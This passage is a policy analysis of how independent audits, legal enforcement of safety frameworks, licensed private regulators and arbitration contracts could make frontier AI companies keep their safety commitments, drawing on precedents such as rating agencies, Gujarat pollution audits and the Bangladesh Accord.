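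The nuclear institute is probably the closest precedent, because it dealt with rare disasters in an industry with few companies. But its inspectors examined machines that engineers understood and that changed slowly. Successful precedents generally had something AI oversight still lacks, such as a visible outcome, cheap compliance or a regulator with the power to stop the work.

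## Which checks from earlier regimes could make AI companies keep their commitments?

Independent audits look like the most promising check on AI companies' safety promises, but evidence from other industries suggests they work much better when someone other than the company chooses and pays the auditor. Few current arrangements work this way. California and the EU now give legal force to the frameworks companies write for themselves, which makes breaking a clear promise riskier but also gives companies a reason to make vague ones. Licensed private regulators could become as lenient as rating agencies if they compete for clients. Contracts with binding arbitration would let outsiders enforce a promise, but only against companies willing to sign.

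### Independent audits

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, launched AVERI, a non-profit institute that promotes audits of AI companies (Fortune, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the audits would work. Auditors would use confidential information to compare a company's conduct with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but not change the conclusions. Its board would get the full report and the public would get a summary, which would lapse if the company's systems changed significantly.

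The audit would cover the whole company, because an accurate check of one model can still mislead. A company's public chatbot might have good safeguards while its staff use a more powerful version without them. So auditors would also look at unreleased models, security, the use of computing power and how managers make decisions.

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, with rough cost estimates:

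| Level | Length | What auditors could catch | What they could miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Undisclosed models; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Careless safety work; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas they did not sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
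| 3 | Several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Unknown methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 soon for the most advanced. The two higher levels were not yet technically feasible in January 2026, so the audits available in the near term would detect mistakes more reliably than deception. At level 1, auditors would largely rely on what the company tells them, which is how factories that kept two sets of payroll books have passed their audits.

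Under the proposal's independence rules, lead auditors could not own shares in the company they audit, audit firms could not sell it consulting services, and people moving between auditor and company would have to wait before taking certain roles. An audit firm should also avoid depending heavily on one client. Other professions often cap one client's share at 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher cap because there are so few clients. A firm that earned all its income in equal fees from six developers would get about 17% from each. To reach 10%, it would need ten such clients, which is most of the industry.

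AEF-1, the first standard for frontier AI evaluations, has similar aims. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, AVERI, RAND and five other organisations founded in December 2025. According to Brundage and colleagues, it asks evaluators to disclose what they examined, what access they lacked, any limits on what they could publish, and any conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Under the standard, their pay must not depend on the result, and they must be free to choose their methods.

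Disclosing a conflict of interest helps readers judge a report, but it doesn't remove the conflict. Investors could know that bond issuers paid the rating agencies, yet the ratings were still too generous. Outsiders also can't easily check how independent an evaluator is. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) had to judge independence from outward signs because companies and evaluators keep their contracts secret.

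*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes a law that would make AI companies pay fees into a common fund. An administrator that neither companies nor auditors control would choose an auditor for each job and pay it from the fund. A separate body would review a random selection of audits, along with any that drew credible complaints. The fund would keep a reserve for repeating audits, and neither the companies nor the original auditors could block a repeat. American drug companies already pay fees towards the government's review of their products but cannot choose the reviewer.

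The pollution trial in Gujarat tested four changes together, and the two AI proposals adopt them to different degrees:

| Change in Gujarat | Brundage and colleagues | Kalkar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than the plant chose the auditor | Companies may choose for now, under standard terms that make it harder to shop around | The fund's administrator chooses |
| A central fund paid | Payment from another source required at level 3 | Yes, from compulsory fees |
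| A second team repeated some measurements | A possible way to inspect auditors' work | Random reviews, with money set aside for repeat audits |
| More accurate auditors earned more | Poor auditors could lose their accreditation | Poor auditors could lose assignments or their official status |

Kalkar and colleagues' plan is closer to what worked in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues accept that letting companies choose their auditors has repeatedly caused problems elsewhere. They wanted progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors, but didn't recommend a specific one because there was little evidence on which works best.

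Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a voluntary fund that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, would help start. This would be quicker than passing a law, but the companies could stop contributing. Kalkar and colleagues see the same weakness in Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust, but the board will need more of Meta's money to continue.

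Companies that signed the 2026 White House accord are hiring their own auditors, much as bond issuers hire rating agencies. An Illinois law enacted in July 2026 goes further by requiring large frontier developers to have an audit of catastrophic risks every year from 2028. The auditors must be competent and "financially independent" of frontier companies. Much will depend on how those terms are applied. If an auditor can count as independent while relying on fees from companies that can replace it, the law won't ensure that audits are honest.

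### Legal force for companies' own promises

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within thirty days. If a developer doesn't follow its framework, the state's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

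The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Zhu explains that signatories must review their framework at least once a year. They must send the EU's AI Office each update within five business days, with a list of the changes and the reasons for them. The code also requires them to give outside evaluators free access to models that could pose systemic risks. Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed by January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues.

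The penalties differ greatly. California's maximum fine for one violation is about the price of a level 2 audit, so it is unlikely to deter a company from breaking a promise that would cost it months of sales to keep. The AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum would be €300 million. Gap's suppliers improved only when failing an audit threatened their orders, which suggests the size of the penalty matters.

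Both regimes are too new for researchers to know whether they deter anyone, but SB 53 gives companies a reason to keep their commitments vague. A company that writes "we will pause" can be fined if it carries on, so a cautious lawyer will prefer "we may consider a pause", which promises almost nothing. Stricter enforcement by California would strengthen that incentive. Britain's Modern Slavery Act has a similar flaw, since a company can comply by stating that it has taken no steps against slavery.

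So far there is no clear sign that companies are responding in this way. Zhu compared three revisions completed before SB 53 took effect with five completed afterward. In the earlier group, 78% of material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or moved a commitment, compared with 72% in the later group. Companies did not clearly announce 60% of material changes in the earlier group and 67% in the later one. Eight revisions are far too few to show what the law did, and companies could have loosened their frameworks in advance because they knew it was coming.

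Minimum legal standards would give companies less reason to keep their frameworks vague. If the law required specific tests, a company would still have to run them even if it deleted them from its framework. Legislators can't yet write a full list of such tests, but they could set rules on approvals, record-keeping and auditors' access.

Zhu proposes a less burdensome remedy, requiring companies to list every material change to a commitment and say whether it made the commitment stronger or weaker. Currently, a company can satisfy the law by explaining in general terms why it revised its framework. When Anthropic updated its policy from version 3.0 to 3.1, it showed all five material changes in a marked-up copy but did not clearly state two of them in its written summaries.

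A complete list would let journalists, customers and regulators see when a company had weakened its promises, though it would not stop the company from doing so. The rule would also have to require companies to keep old versions online. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance document, so readers cannot check its account of what changed. Zhu also found nine cases in which developers replaced a file without changing its version number or web address, and two of those replacements made material changes. In the EU, the AI Office already receives every update from signatories and could compile the list itself.

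### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) argues that governments move too slowly and have too few technical staff to write detailed rules for AI. It proposes that a government set a required outcome, such as a limit on accidents, and supervise private regulators that compete to sell companies the rules and inspections to achieve it. Every company would have to hire one of these regulators. This differs from self-regulation because elected governments, rather than companies, would decide what level of safety is required.

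Dean Ball's 2025 proposal, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, would make certification optional. A developer could ask a government-authorised private body to certify that it met a high standard of care, and certification would protect it from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. If a criminal used a certified company's model to commit fraud, for instance, the victims could not sue the company for failing to prevent it. The private body would oversee the whole company rather than each model, because models change almost every week.

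The rating agencies had both features that Ball wants to combine. They competed for clients, and American rules gave their ratings legal value regardless of their accuracy. When Fitch's growth gave issuers more choice, the other agencies' ratings became more generous and less accurate.

Suppose, with invented figures, that protection from lawsuits is worth $50 million to a developer. Meeting a strict certifier's demands would cost it $20 million, and meeting a lenient one's would cost $5 million. The developer gains $30 million from the strict certifier and $45 million from the lenient one, so it chooses the lenient one. Raising the value of the protection to $100 million adds $50 million to both gains, so the developer still chooses the lenient certifier.

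The choice changes if the government might cancel a lenient certifier's authority, and with it the protection of every company it had certified. If protection is worth $50 million, the developer prefers the strict certifier once the chance of cancellation exceeds 30%, because 30% of $50 million equals the $15 million it saves through leniency. If protection is worth $100 million, the threshold falls to 15%. Valuable legal protection can therefore encourage strict certification, but only if the government is good at spotting lenient certifiers.

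Governments will find it hardest to tell strict certifiers from lax ones when the risks are catastrophic, because both will have the same record until a disaster happens. Clark and Hadfield illustrate their plan with attacks that trick the AI in commercial drones, which a government could test for repeatedly. They treat the credit rating agencies and the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX as warnings, and are more encouraged by private certification of medical devices and approved regulators of lawyers in Britain. Kalkar and colleagues want licensed verifiers to examine everyday uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, as well as catastrophic risks. Everyday failures would give governments some evidence about which verifiers do careful work, though not necessarily about how well those verifiers judge rare dangers.

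American states have begun with voluntary versions. California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, lets the state recognise verification organisations that show expertise, independence and documented methods, but no developer has to hire one. Connecticut will test up to five such organisations, and companies that pass verification can use the result as supporting evidence in civil lawsuits. This legal benefit is a weaker reward than Ball's, so companies have less reason to seek an easy certificate, but also less reason to take part.

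A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026 would require assessments of very large developers every six months by organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce. A separate federal draft would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Rating agencies had similar protection in practice because courts dismissed investors' claims. But without any protection, a small audit firm might refuse to examine the most dangerous systems for fear of a ruinous lawsuit. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting only auditors who follow established good practice, so careless auditors could still be sued.

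### Contracts with binding arbitration

The Bangladesh Accord shows how companies can make their promises enforceable without a new law. Clark and Hadfield note that brands made both their safety standards and their promises to fund safety programmes subject to arbitration. The board included union representatives, and a representative of the International Labour Organization chaired it.

An AI version could start with a few specific promises, such as completing certain tests before release and giving auditors agreed access. Developers would make these promises in a contract with an outside organisation with the right to bring a claim. If the organisation suspected a breach, it would first ask the developer to correct it and then go to arbitrators, who could see confidential evidence in private. The arbitrators could order the developer to run a missing test or pay for an outside review,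 and courts could enforce the order.

The main advantage of a contract enforced by arbitration is that a developer could not change its promises on its own while the contract lasted, as it can with its safety framework. But the promises would have to be precise, because arbitrators can do little to enforce wording such as "may consider".

Finding an outside organisation to enforce AI companies' commitments would be harder than it was in Bangladesh, where unions represented the people at risk and had reason to sue. The potential victims of an AI catastrophe are the general public. Employees might partly take on this role, since they can see what happens inside a company, and more than a thousand of them have signed a joint letter about slowing AI development. But their jobs and shares could make them reluctant to bring a claim.

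The Accord is only modest evidence that arbitration itself makes companies keep their commitments, because repair rates were similar under the Alliance, which had no arbitration. Several American retailers also refused to join the Accord partly because of arbitration, so the AI companies that most need a binding contract may be the least willing to sign one.

Antitrust law is another obstacle, especially to a joint pause, which governments may have to require by law. Ball warns that even sharing safety information directly could create legal risk, and suggests that a government or private governance body act as an intermediary. A contract on tests, security and audits would probably carry less antitrust risk than a pause, because each developer would still decide what to build and sell.

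### Cost, secrecy and the shortage of auditors

Audit fees are small for the leading companies. Yearly audits of twelve developers at $5 million each would cost $60 million, less than the hundreds of millions needed to train a single leading model. Delays to releases could cost much more, and a small start-up might abandon a product rather than pay for an audit. Governments could exempt smaller developers or require only a basic audit of them. But Gujarat's underpaid audits suggest that low fees would make audits less reliable.

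Companies also have good reason to worry about leaks, since a leak of model weights could itself cause a disaster. But Raji and colleagues found that every audit system they surveyed in other fields had a way to give auditors confidential information. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that evaluators could work on the company's devices, with logged or escorted access and limits on taking copies away. It also warns that evaluators' findings could become less independent if the company has too much control over their notes.

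Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing the findings have already begun. They propose that an independent arbitrator settle disputes over access, and that auditors be free to report that they lacked the evidence to reach a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors assume the worst when a company withholds information without good reason. Under either rule, a company could still keep secrets, but doing so would not get it a clean report. The industry's own position is looser, since the Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) supports outside assessments "where appropriate" and so lets companies decide when that is.

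The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluations of frontier AI at specialist non-profits and government institutes. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, about 15 to 20. Kalkar and colleagues add that many evaluators share friends, former employers and beliefs about AI risk with the people they assess, so both groups could miss the same problems. The EU code allows for the shortage by requiring outside evaluations only if a developer can find qualified evaluators.

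Audit teams can include people who aren't AI safety specialists. Accountants can check whether managers followed their own procedures, and security firms already test companies' defences against hackers. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training academics to work on audits part-time. Illinois has allowed about a year and a half before its audits begin, which gives firms some time to recruit. If every developer needed a thorough audit at once, many would probably get a superficial one, so starting with the few companies building the most capable models would be safer.
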